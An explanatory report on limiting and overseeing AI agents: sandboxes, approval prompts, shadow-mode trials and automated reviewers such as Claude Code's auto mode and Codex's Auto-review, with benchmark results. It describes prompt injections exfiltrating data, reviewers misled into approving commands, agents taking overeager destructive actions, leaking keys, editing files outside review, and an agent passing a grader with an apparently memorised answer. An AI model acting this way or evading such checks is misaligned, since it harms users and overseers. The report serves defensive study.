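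The retailer's tests should record every outgoing request, because checking the agent's replies is a poor way to catch such leaks. In *Silent Egress* (2026), 95% of successful attacks sent data out only through network requests, while the visible reply looked harmless.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, an optional setting for people who handle sensitive data, puts tighter limits on how data can leave. It restricts web browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off ChatGPT's agent mode. Hidden instructions in a stored page or an uploaded file can still reach the model and make its answer wrong. OpenAI also rates reading from trusted apps as a medium risk, because the apps can supply sensitive data that then leaves by another route.

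### Shadow mode

Read-only access can also produce evidence about whether an agent should get more access. In shadow mode, the agent proposes an action, a person decides what to do, and the organisation compares the two. The comparison is most informative if the person decides before seeing the proposal, since people may copy a proposal they have seen. Hospitals call this a silent trial, and they use it to test prediction tools on real patients without affecting their care.

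*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model at a children's hospital in Toronto that used ultrasound images to predict whether an infant's swollen kidney would need surgery for a blockage. The main measure of its performance was the probability that it scored a randomly chosen blocked kidney higher than an unblocked one, where 0.50 is no better than guessing.

| Stage | Kidneys | Score |
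|---|---|---|
| Test on held-back images | About 330 | 0.90 |
| First silent trial | 523 | 0.50 |
| First silent trial, after repair | 523 | 0.85 |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 711 | 0.91 |

In the first silent trial, the model classified every kidney as blocked. The researchers suspected that the new patients' ages and the side of the affected kidney were the cause, but adjusting for these barely helped. The main cause was that the hospital had trained the model on JPEG files, while the new images were PNG files. Converting them fixed most of the problem.

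Despite its good score, the model wrongly flagged 46% of the unblocked kidneys in the second trial, while catching 97% of the blocked ones. Because only 75 of the 711 kidneys were blocked, about four in five of its alarms were false. The researchers had set it to miss as few blockages as possible, but a retailer that flagged refunds for fraud this way would annoy many honest customers.

The case supports running an agent on live inputs before giving it more access. The retailer's test tickets might record prices in dollars while the live system uses cents, and a shadow period would expose the resulting errors before any money moved. The case applies less well to an agent's later steps, because an agent's actions change what it sees next, while the kidney model made one prediction per case and its predictions didn't alter the image. Nobody was trying to deceive the kidney model either, as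 someone might with an agent.

The reliability of a silent trial also depends on the answers used to check it. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* identified 75 relevant studies and found that many more reported technical scores than reported checking the model's output against what was clinically true. As of February 2026, there were no formal guidelines for such trials, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Some outcomes are easy to check. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* compared hidden predictions for 1,052 admissions with how long the patients actually stayed. The retailer has no neutral measure of a correct refund, because its staff make mistakes too.

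Suppose the refund agent proposes decisions on 900 tickets in a month and disagrees with staff on 45. A manager reviews those 45 and finds the agent wrong on 30, or 3.3% of all tickets. The agent and staff may also have made the same mistakes on some of the other 855. If the manager checks 100 of those and finds no errors, up to about 3% of them could still be wrong. That would add about 25 wrong decisions and nearly double the agent's total.

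Shadow mode can therefore reveal wrong refunds, but not how the agent reacts to the results of its own actions. The agent never sends a payment, so it never faces a timeout that could lead it to pay twice. If it proposes offering half the price of a broken kettle, it won't see the customer's angry reply, because the customer received the staff member's offer instead. Once the agent and the staff member choose different steps, the rest of the ticket shows only what followed from the staff member's choice. If the agent matches staff on 95% of steps and a ticket takes five steps, they agree on every step in about 77% of tickets (0.95⁵).

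The retailer also can't learn from a read-only trial how customers would adapt. Fraudsters might discover that the agent accepts a certain excuse and start using it, but not while staff make every decision. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials for studying how a medical model behaves in natural conditions, but treats randomised trials as the way to measure its effect on patients. The retailer could similarly let the agent handle a random selection of small refunds, then compare losses and complaints with those from small refunds handled by staff. Before risking real money, it could run the agent against a copy of the payment system that sometimes times out, and count how often the agent pays the same refund twice.

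## How sandboxes limit an agent, and what the limits cost

Read-only access doesn't help when an agent's job is to change something. Suppose the retailer's developers want a coding agent to fix an error in the program that calculates refunds. The agent has to edit the program and run tests, but it could also delete the wrong folder or send customer records to a stranger. A sandbox enforces limits on what the agent can do. For example, it might let the agent edit only the refund program's files and connect only to approved websites, and block it from acting as the computer's administrator.

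### Files, network and system privileges

A program can open a file or contact a website only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can block the request. A sandbox gives the kernel stricter rules for the agent's commands, and every program those commands start inherits the same rules. OpenAI's examples of such programs are version-control tools, package managers and test runners. An agent that the sandbox stops from deleting a file directly therefore can't delete it by writing and running a script either.

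File limits typically let the agent write only in a chosen folder. *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, by the OpenAI engineer Wiesen, explains how the company's coding agent does this. The sandbox has its own identity, which can write only in the project folder and any others the user adds. Windows allows a write only if both the developer and the sandbox have permission, so the agent can't change a payroll file outside those folders even if the developer can.

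Network limits were harder to enforce. OpenAI's first Windows version changed the settings that programs use to reach the internet, so that common tools would fail to connect. But a program that didn't use those settings could still connect. The current version runs the agent's commands under a separate Windows account, and a firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from that account. A sandbox can also allow some sites by sending all traffic through a proxy, a program that relays requests only to sites on an approved list.

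An agent should run as an ordinary user with no way to become an administrator, because an administrator can remove the sandbox's other limits, for example by changing firewall rules or making a protected folder writable.

Enforcing these rules needn't slow the agent down much. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox that starts a command in about 6 milliseconds, compared with about 300 for Docker, a common tool for isolating programs. If an agent ran 60 commands, each in a new sandbox, starting them would take about 18 seconds with Docker and less than half a second with Sandlock.

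Choosing the rules is harder, because nobody knows in advance which commands an agent will run. Wang and Zheng give the example of an agent that needs the network to install software but not to run the tests that follow. Sandlock lets the harness remove network access between the two steps. Similarly, the setup phase in the cloud version of Codex can use the network and stored passwords, but the system removes the passwords before the agent starts work, and the agent is offline by default.

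Many users have no sandbox unless they turn one on. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, rates Codex's investment in sandboxing the most serious of the group. Claude Code's sandbox was optional, and Mistral Vibe had none.

### Codex's modes and approval settings

Codex has a sandbox mode, which sets what the agent can do, and an approval policy, which sets when it must ask first. The sandbox mode can be read-only, workspace-write or full access. Workspace-write lets the agent edit files and run commands in the project folder, while full access removes the file and network limits. The approval policy can require Codex to ask before running any command outside a trusted set ("untrusted"), only when it needs to cross the sandbox's boundary ("on request"), or never. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes how the settings combine.

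| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | What Codex does |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | On request | Reads files and answers questions; asks before editing, running commands or using the network |
| Read-only | Never | Only reads files |
| Workspace-write | Untrusted | Edits project files; asks before running untrusted commands |
| Workspace-write | On request | Edits and runs commands in the project folder; asks before editing elsewhere or using the network |
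| Full access | Never | Acts without a sandbox or approvals |

The effect of setting Codex never to ask for approval depends on the sandbox. In read-only mode the setting makes Codex stricter, because nobody can approve an exception, but with full access it removes the last check.

Codex recommends workspace-write with approval on request for folders under version control, where developers can undo changes. With these settings, the retailer's agent can correct the refund calculation and run the tests without interrupting anyone. It has to ask before downloading a software library. If the retailer changes the approval policy to "never", the download fails and the agent must work without the library.

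OpenAI restricts its own employees' use of Codex in a similar way, according to *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026). Administrators permit only the read-only and workspace-write modes, and employees can't override this. Codex can reach expected destinations, such as OpenAI's own domains, without approval, but it needs approval for unfamiliar domains and can't reach blocked ones, such as the text-sharing site Pastebin. Web searches use stored results rather than live pages. Rules also let some routine commands, such as viewing proposed code changes on GitHub, run outside the sandbox without approval.

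The retailer could similarly allow the site that supplies its software libraries, block public file-sharing sites, and require approval for everything else. But an agent that can reach an approved code-hosting site to download a library may also be able to upload the retailer's code there. Wang and Zheng therefore recommend rules that distinguish between types of request to the same site.

### Boundary-Bench

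*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much restrictions like these reduce an agent's performance. Its benchmark, Boundary-Bench, takes 89 command-line tasks, such as compiling a program or setting up a web server, from an existing coding benchmark. It runs each task at three levels, each adding restrictions to the one before.

At the open level, the agent has administrator rights and unrestricted access to files and the network. At the middle level, it runs as an ordinary user, with no added limits on files or general internet access. At the strictest level, it can write only to its working folder and a few temporary and program folders, can connect only to a fixed list of 205 domains and the model's supplier, and cannot regain administrator rights. The agent isn't told about the restrictions and discovers them when an action fails with an ordinary system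 error.

The researchers tested 12 pairs of model and harness. OpenAI's models ran in Codex, Anthropic's in Claude Code, Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, and the other four in Terminus-2. Each pair attempted every task three times at each level, for a total of 9,612 runs.

| Model | Success, open | Success, ordinary user | Success, strictest | Change in cost, open to strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | +29% |
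| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | +23% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | +16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | +21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | +33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | +19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | +35% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | +47% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | +31% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | +34% |
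| MiniMax M3 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | +36% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | +167% |

Every pair completed fewer tasks and cost more at the strictest level. Success rates fell by between 7.1 percentage points for Grok 4.5 and 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5. Grok's cost rose by far the most, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose the least but its success rate fell by 18.0 points.

Removing administrator rights caused most of the drop in success. The average across the 12 pairs fell from about 74% to 61% when the agents became ordinary users, then to 59% when the researchers added the other restrictions. An ordinary user usually can't write to system folders anyway, so the file limits may have made little further difference. An organisation whose agents never had administrator rights should therefore expect a smaller drop than the comparison with the open level suggests. None of the levels restricts only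 the network, so the effect of that limit alone can't be determined from this experiment.

### Impossible tasks and failed workarounds

Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible at the strictest level. Six required the agent to write to a protected folder, for example to install a program for every user of the computer. The seventh required a file from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, which wasn't on the approved list. The grader still passed 13 runs of this task because the agent submitted the expected number. In at least one of those runs, the agent had not obtained the data. It may have memorised the answer in training.

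Excluding the seven impossible tasks, the success rate falls by 2.4 to 13.5 points and cost rises by about 5% to 68%. Grok 4.5 spent about $48 on those seven tasks at the strictest level, compared with about $1.30 at the open level, which accounts for 60% of its extra cost. A spending limit on each task would have prevented much of this waste, though a limit set too low would also stop tasks the agent could have finished.

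Agents rarely gave up when the sandbox blocked them. On the 82 tasks that remained possible, the share of runs that ended early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. The share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that produced a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%. Some agents kept trying the same blocked route. In runs with complete logs and at least one refused network connection, the sandbox refused an average of 10.5 connections, though some of these were automatic retries by software.

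To see why costs rose, Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks, at both the open and strictest levels. From the open level to the strictest, the success rate stayed at about 84% on one task but fell from 90% to 29% on the other, which involved training an image classifier. The median cost roughly tripled on both. In nearly all cases, the extra cost came from building a workaround, such as compiling tools from source code because the agent couldn't install them normally.

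These workarounds stayed inside the sandbox, so they broke no rules, unlike the edits to protected files in Lim and Neo's audits.

### Why open scores are a poor guide

A test in an open environment measures whether an agent can solve a task by any available method. In a restricted environment, the result also depends on whether the usual method is still available and how well the agent finds another. Boundary-Bench shows this by dividing the 82 possible tasks by whether the benchmark's sample solution still worked at the strictest level.

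For the 50 tasks where it did, average success fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%, a drop that could be due to chance. For the other 32, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. The two groups had similar scores in the open environment, so those scores were almost useless for predicting which tasks would have the larger drop.

The restrictions also changed the gaps between models. GPT-5.6 Terra beat Claude Opus 4.8 by about four points in the open environment, but they tied at the strictest level. Claude Sonnet 5 trailed Opus 4.8 by 1.5 points without restrictions and by 8.2 points with them. A retailer choosing between these models from a public leaderboard could therefore pick the wrong one for its own sandbox.

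However, small differences in the table shouldn't decide the choice. Each success rate comes from only three attempts at each of 89 tasks. Even if all 267 runs were independent, a rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about six points either way. Chance is probably why four models appear to do slightly better at the strictest level than as ordinary users. The general decline is much better supported, since all 12 pairs got worse.

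The results also depend on the software that runs the model. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate in the open environment was 71.9% with Codex but 34.5% with Grok Build. Claude Fable 5's results partly reflect Claude Opus 4.8, which answered 29.9% of Fable 5's requests under Anthropic's safety rules.

Davidovich and colleagues work for Accomplish AI, which funded the study. They used coding tasks and measured the drawbacks of restrictions, not how much harm they prevented. The retailer can't use the figures to predict how a refund agent will perform, but it could copy the method by running a known solution to each task in the sandbox before testing the agent there. If the known solution fails, the agent will probably need extra time and money, and the task may be impossible.

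### The pressure to switch restrictions off

Users face these drawbacks every day, while the harm a sandbox prevents may be rare and invisible. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that some Codex users switched to full access, while others approved commands they didn't fully understand or wrote exceptions that were much too broad. A sizeable minority of users in OpenAI's internal traffic had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. Since a Python program can delete files or send data, that exception removes most of the protection.

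In an example based on OpenAI's internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions needed to leave the sandbox. At that rate, a developer whose agent took 500 actions a day would face 36 approval requests daily. OpenAI now offers to send such requests to an automated reviewer instead, which reduces interruptions without widening the sandbox.

According to Wiesen, Codex had no sandbox on Windows when he joined the team in September 2025, so Windows users had to either approve nearly every command or give the agent full access. The lack of a sandbox therefore gave them a reason to remove restrictions.

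Some task failures are a deliberate result of the policy. If the retailer decides that no agent may install software for every user of a computer, tasks that require this should fail. Slower work can also be acceptable when an agent has to find a safer route.

Other problems result from poor configuration. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists user reports of the Codex sandbox blocking access to graphics processors, which many machine-learning programs need. Users turned off all the sandbox's protections to get their work done. Others did so because Codex crashed on versions of Linux that lacked a feature the sandbox required. These users may not have wanted an agent with unrestricted access to files and the network.

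Boundary-Bench contains a different kind of configuration error. In one task, agents had to build the database program SQLite. Many built it in the folder where they could write, but the grader checked only the places where an administrator would have installed it, so all 36 runs at the strictest level failed. After the researchers corrected the grader, 80.6% of those runs passed. The success rates in the table use the original graders, so they slightly overstate the effect of the restrictions.

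To separate the two kinds of drawback, an organisation can ask whether it would still want a particular block if someone pointed it out. The retailer probably wants to stop its coding agent from reading payroll files, even if this makes some tasks harder, but it has no reason to stop the agent from saving temporary test results. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends adjusting the sandbox's boundary when too many routine actions need review, for example by adding a narrow folder where the agent can write, which leaves the other restrictions in place.

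Fixed rules will still be wrong for some tasks. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) predict that users will quickly disable blanket restrictions, such as a sandbox with no network access, to get work done. They propose putting a small sandbox around each sensitive operation and changing its rules according to the request. A tool could then write to the project folder for one task and only read it for another. They have tried this on one real tool server so far, and the developers of each tool must add the sandboxes themselves.

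### Permitted tools and trusted programs

A perfectly enforced sandbox still allows any harm that the agent can do with its permitted tools. It would not have stopped Claude Code from deleting the database credentials in Qu and colleagues' test, because the agent needed write access to the folder it was tidying. Backups would have limited the damage.

Permitted actions can also be harmful in combination. Adam and colleagues observed Claude 4.5 Haiku copy a settings file containing a private access key into a new project and then publish the project on GitHub, as the user had asked. Copying files and publishing code were both legitimate, but together they exposed the key. A rule that checks each action separately would probably miss this.

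A sandbox may not cover all of the agent's tools. OpenAI's *Permissions* explains that Codex's permission profiles apply to commands on the user's computer, while connected apps and browser tools have their own controls. If a retailer gives its agent a payments connector, a rule against editing files outside the project won't stop the agent from issuing a $5,000 refund.

Some sandboxes also do little to limit what an agent can read. Codex can read files almost anywhere on the computer by default, and Boundary-Bench's strictest level restricted changes to files but not reading them. In both cases, keeping private data on the computer depends heavily on the network limits.

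The boundary also depends on every trusted program that later uses the agent's output. Suppose the coding agent can write only in the refund project's folder, but another program runs the scripts in that folder every night with full access to the customer database. A script the agent writes could then change customer records, even though the agent itself can't reach the database. OpenAI warns that scripts, build steps and start-up files need particular care for this reason.

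Configuration files pose a similar risk because they can determine what other software runs. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* makes blocking changes to them a mandatory control, even inside the agent's working folder. Codex makes some of these files read-only by default, including its own project settings. In 2026, researchers reported boundary failures in several coding agents. Punto Informatico's *Fuga dalla sandbox* attributes nearly all the cases in one July study to trusted outside software acting on what the agent had written.

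The retailer could reduce this risk by running the nightly program in its own sandbox, with access only to the records it needs. It could also require a developer to review new scripts before the program runs them, although that protection depends on the developer noticing any problems.

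## How well people and automated reviewers judge agent actions

Even with a well-designed sandbox, the retailer's coding agent will sometimes need to do something outside it, such as download a library or run a script on live customer data. An approval gate holds the action until a person or an automated reviewer allows it. Either reviewer has to pick out a few dangerous requests from many routine ones.

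### Approval fatigue

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. Most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful user would approve too, so the rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But it does suggest that many people have stopped reading the prompts, a habit known as approval fatigue. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for its work. Part of the difference is probably unrelated to safety, since users also reject plans when they want a different approach. Still, users make one decision about a plan for work they care about, while permission prompts can interrupt a developer hundreds of times a day.

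Users' settings are stronger evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program to run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off altogether.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative; some cases involved both. For example, a prompt may show that the agent wants to run a set-up script without showing which files the script will delete.

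Asking a reviewer for approval more often can therefore make an approval gate less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. Routine requests in the busier system use up attention the reviewer will need for dangerous ones, even though that system looks safer. Reviewers in the same study labeled 125 actions and agreed only moderately about which were risky, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A reviewer's measured error rate therefore depends partly on who decided which actions were dangerous.

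### The study of 1,053 testers

An approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous actions people catch, because nobody knows how many of the approved actions were dangerous. To measure how many they catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Anthropic also had auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, judge the same commands.

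| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. If either could have blocked a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Fatigue is the most likely explanation, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even the early rate was poor, so showing fewer prompts wouldn't be enough by itself.

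The testers weren't working on their own code and lost nothing if a bad command ran, so a developer responsible for a live database might read more carefully. But people who know they are being tested may take extra care. Dangerous commands may also come up less than once per session in ordinary work, which makes it harder to stay alert.

Auto mode's score of 89% is also open to doubt because Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the study used. If many testers saw the same few, the score depends heavily on those few. Anthropic also doesn't say how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in these sessions, although a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. But only a very large bias could explain the whole gap of 75 percentage points, so auto mode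 is probably better than a typical user at spotting obvious dangers, though this may not be true of subtle ones.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode sends only some actions to its reviewing model. Anthropic's *permission modes*, the product's current documentation, and Anthropic's earlier engineering account together describe the following steps:

1. The software applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, block it or require a prompt. It sets aside rules broad enough to let any program run.
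2. It allows actions that only read data, along with edits to most files in the project folder, because developers can review those edits through version control.
3. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a fast filter. The filter answers only yes or no, and blocks when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags an action, the model examines it again and reasons through the decision.
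5. If the model still blocks the action, the agent can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets prompts again.

The reviewing model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent therefore can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach the reviewer. This works well when the problem is visible in the request and the command. In one case at Anthropic, auto mode caught an agent choosing a role with full administrative control after a user had asked for read-only access to billing data.

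The drawback is that the reviewer can't check facts found only in the tool results. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job 4812, the reviewer can't tell whose job that is.

In March 2026, Anthropic reported how often the reviewer blocked harmless actions (its false-positive rate) and how often it let dangerous ones through (its false-negative rate). The harmless actions were drawn from 10,000 real tool calls by employees. The dangerous ones were 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

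| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. Suppose 10 of an agent's next 10,000 actions are dangerous. At these rates, the filter alone would block about 850 harmless actions and miss perhaps one dangerous one. With both stages, auto mode would block about 40 harmless actions and miss about two dangerous ones. Most users would accept that trade-off for ordinary coding, but the retailer might not for payments.

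The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic took those cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), but that request didn't authorise it to overwrite the code's shared history. Similarly, a manager who tells the refund agent to "sort out this complaint" hasn't approved a $900 payment.

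Anthropic has changed auto mode since March. According to the current documentation, a user's approval lets a blocked action proceed only if it names the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, and it normally covers that action once. The reviewer also treats an instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block. That instruction can be lost if the software shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a blocking rule for anything that must never happen.

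Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about the systems it was protecting, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. These were deliberate attacks, so the improvement may not apply to cases where permission was misread.

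### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex's equivalent, Auto-review, reviews only actions that need approval under the user's settings, mostly requests to cross the sandbox boundary. In the example from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 of 10,000 actions needed to leave the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied 7. The agent found a safer alternative after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

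Auto-review receives more of the session than auto mode does. According to OpenAI, it reads tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, and can look up missing information. It could therefore check who owns job 4812, but a misleading explanation or planted text could also influence it. When Anthropic gave its own reviewer this extra material, the reviewer did worse on overeager actions. The Trajectory Labs evaluation tested both products on the same prompt injections, but the underlying models also differed, so the results don't show which design is better.

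Each denial includes an instruction to the agent not to seek the same outcome another way. Auto-review stops the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer may refuse it again.

In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager cases. Auto mode caught 83%, but its cases came from real sessions, and synthetic ones may be easier to recognise. Auto-review also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. This test treats a user's approval as evidence that a request was harmless, which Anthropic's study of testers gives good reason to doubt. Some of the 0.9% that Auto-review refused may have been dangerous.

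OpenAI warns that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security. OpenAI's own testers misled it into approving some commands. Auto-review doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, so it wouldn't stop an agent from deleting the wrong files in a folder the agent is allowed to edit. Trębacz and colleagues add that it doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look routine.

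### AmPermBench and ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test of auto mode, found a much higher miss rate. It introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for an agent to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The requests vary in how clearly they name the target, how many items they could cover, and how much is at stake. A user might say "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention" when several jobs have similar names and one belongs to a colleague.

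Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the dangerous ones (margin of error 73.8% to 87.4%).

| Actions | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the model reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits, not reviewed | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

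The file edits explain part of the gap between this 81.0% miss rate and Anthropic's 17%. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it often edited the project file that recorded the jobs or stored items, and auto mode allows such edits without review. Leaving them out lowers the miss rate only to 70.3%, so most of the gap must have other causes.

The figures differ partly because of the tasks. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and the reviewer couldn't see the tool results that would have distinguished them. The labelling also differed. Anthropic counted actions that a person had refused or flagged, while Ji and colleagues counted any action on a target that didn't match the ticket, owner and environment in the request, whether or not anybody would have objected. A model applied this rule and agreed with a human annotator on 44 of 50 actions.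 Ji and colleagues say their figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's.

The reviewer became stricter when more was at stake, but not much more accurate. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% on low-stakes versions of the tasks to 74.7% on high-stakes versions, while the share of harmless actions it blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks, a difference of about four tasks that could easily be due to chance.

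Ji and colleagues ran the test in April 2026 on one model, with simulated systems, and both the reviewer and its rules have changed since. But auto mode still doesn't review most edits within the project folder. The risk depends on what an organisation keeps there. Version control can undo a bad edit to ordinary source code, but if the retailer's refund limit is in a project file that the payment system reads immediately, an edit could cost money before anyone reviews it.

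### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic looked for harm in everyday use, which tests with planted or ambiguous requests don't measure. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database.

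Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other level of severity that Anthropic tested.

However, users chose which mode to work in, and riskier work may be more common in manual sessions because Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. In an invented example, suppose 8% of flagged sessions on live systems involve serious harm in either mode, compared with 1% of other flagged sessions. If live systems accounted for 75% of flagged manual sessions and 20% of flagged auto mode sessions, the rates of serious harm would be 6.25% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode. That is almost exactly the gap Anthropic found, even though the two modes in this example are equally safe.

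Other differences could bias the comparison in either direction. People may use auto mode for longer tasks, which have more chances to go wrong. Looking only at flagged sessions could favour auto mode if blocked attempts also get sessions flagged, because that would add sessions in which no harm occurred. Randomly assigning users to one mode or the other would remove these problems. Until someone does that, the comparison only weakly supports the claim that auto mode prevents harm, and the study of testers is better evidence.

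### Rules that users write in advance

Users could set rules beforehand instead of deciding on each action as it comes up. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the tasks they had given it, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

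Participants in one group approved or denied each action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the participant. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| Method | Unrequested actions blocked | Necessary actions completed | Prompts |
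|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 94.1% | 18.0 |
| Model review, then participant | 53.9% | 96.9% | 10.0 |
| Rules set in advance | 39.6% | High | 10.9 |

The rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, the group that wrote them had a blocking rate 20.1 percentage points lower than the group that reviewed every action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they saw. Every action that involved private information was unnecessary, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything useful, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it. All three groups reported feeling similarly in control.

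In the second group, the model sent all seven unrequested actions and three of the eleven necessary ones to the participants, who approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions. If the model had instead blocked every action it was unsure about, it would have stopped all seven unrequested actions, but also the three necessary ones.

Some approvals may have been sensible. Yan counted calling the airport to confirm a flight as unrequested, but 30 of the 34 people who decided on every action allowed it, perhaps because they found it useful. Excluding that action lowers this group's approval rate for unrequested actions from 40.3% to 32.4%. The simulation involved no real money or data. Recruitment also wasn't fully random, though the result was similar among the participants Yan assigned randomly.

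These participants caught a far higher share than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. The two studies measured different things, but their differences suggest what helps people catch bad actions. Yan's participants read plain descriptions that included the amount or recipient, made at most 18 decisions, and faced an unrequested action in more than a third of them. Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad shell command, sometimes after dozens of routine ones.

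### Judging effects instead of commands

Sometimes even a careful reviewer can't judge a command from its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a settings file in the project. In one project it removes only temporary files, while in another it removes the source code and its history. A reviewer who sees only the command has to either approve it in both projects or reject it in both.

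Their system, Caper, runs the command before deciding whether to allow it. It saves a snapshot of the agent's working environment, runs the command there with the network turned off, and records what changed. A model then compares a short report of the effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent sees the output. If not, the system restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

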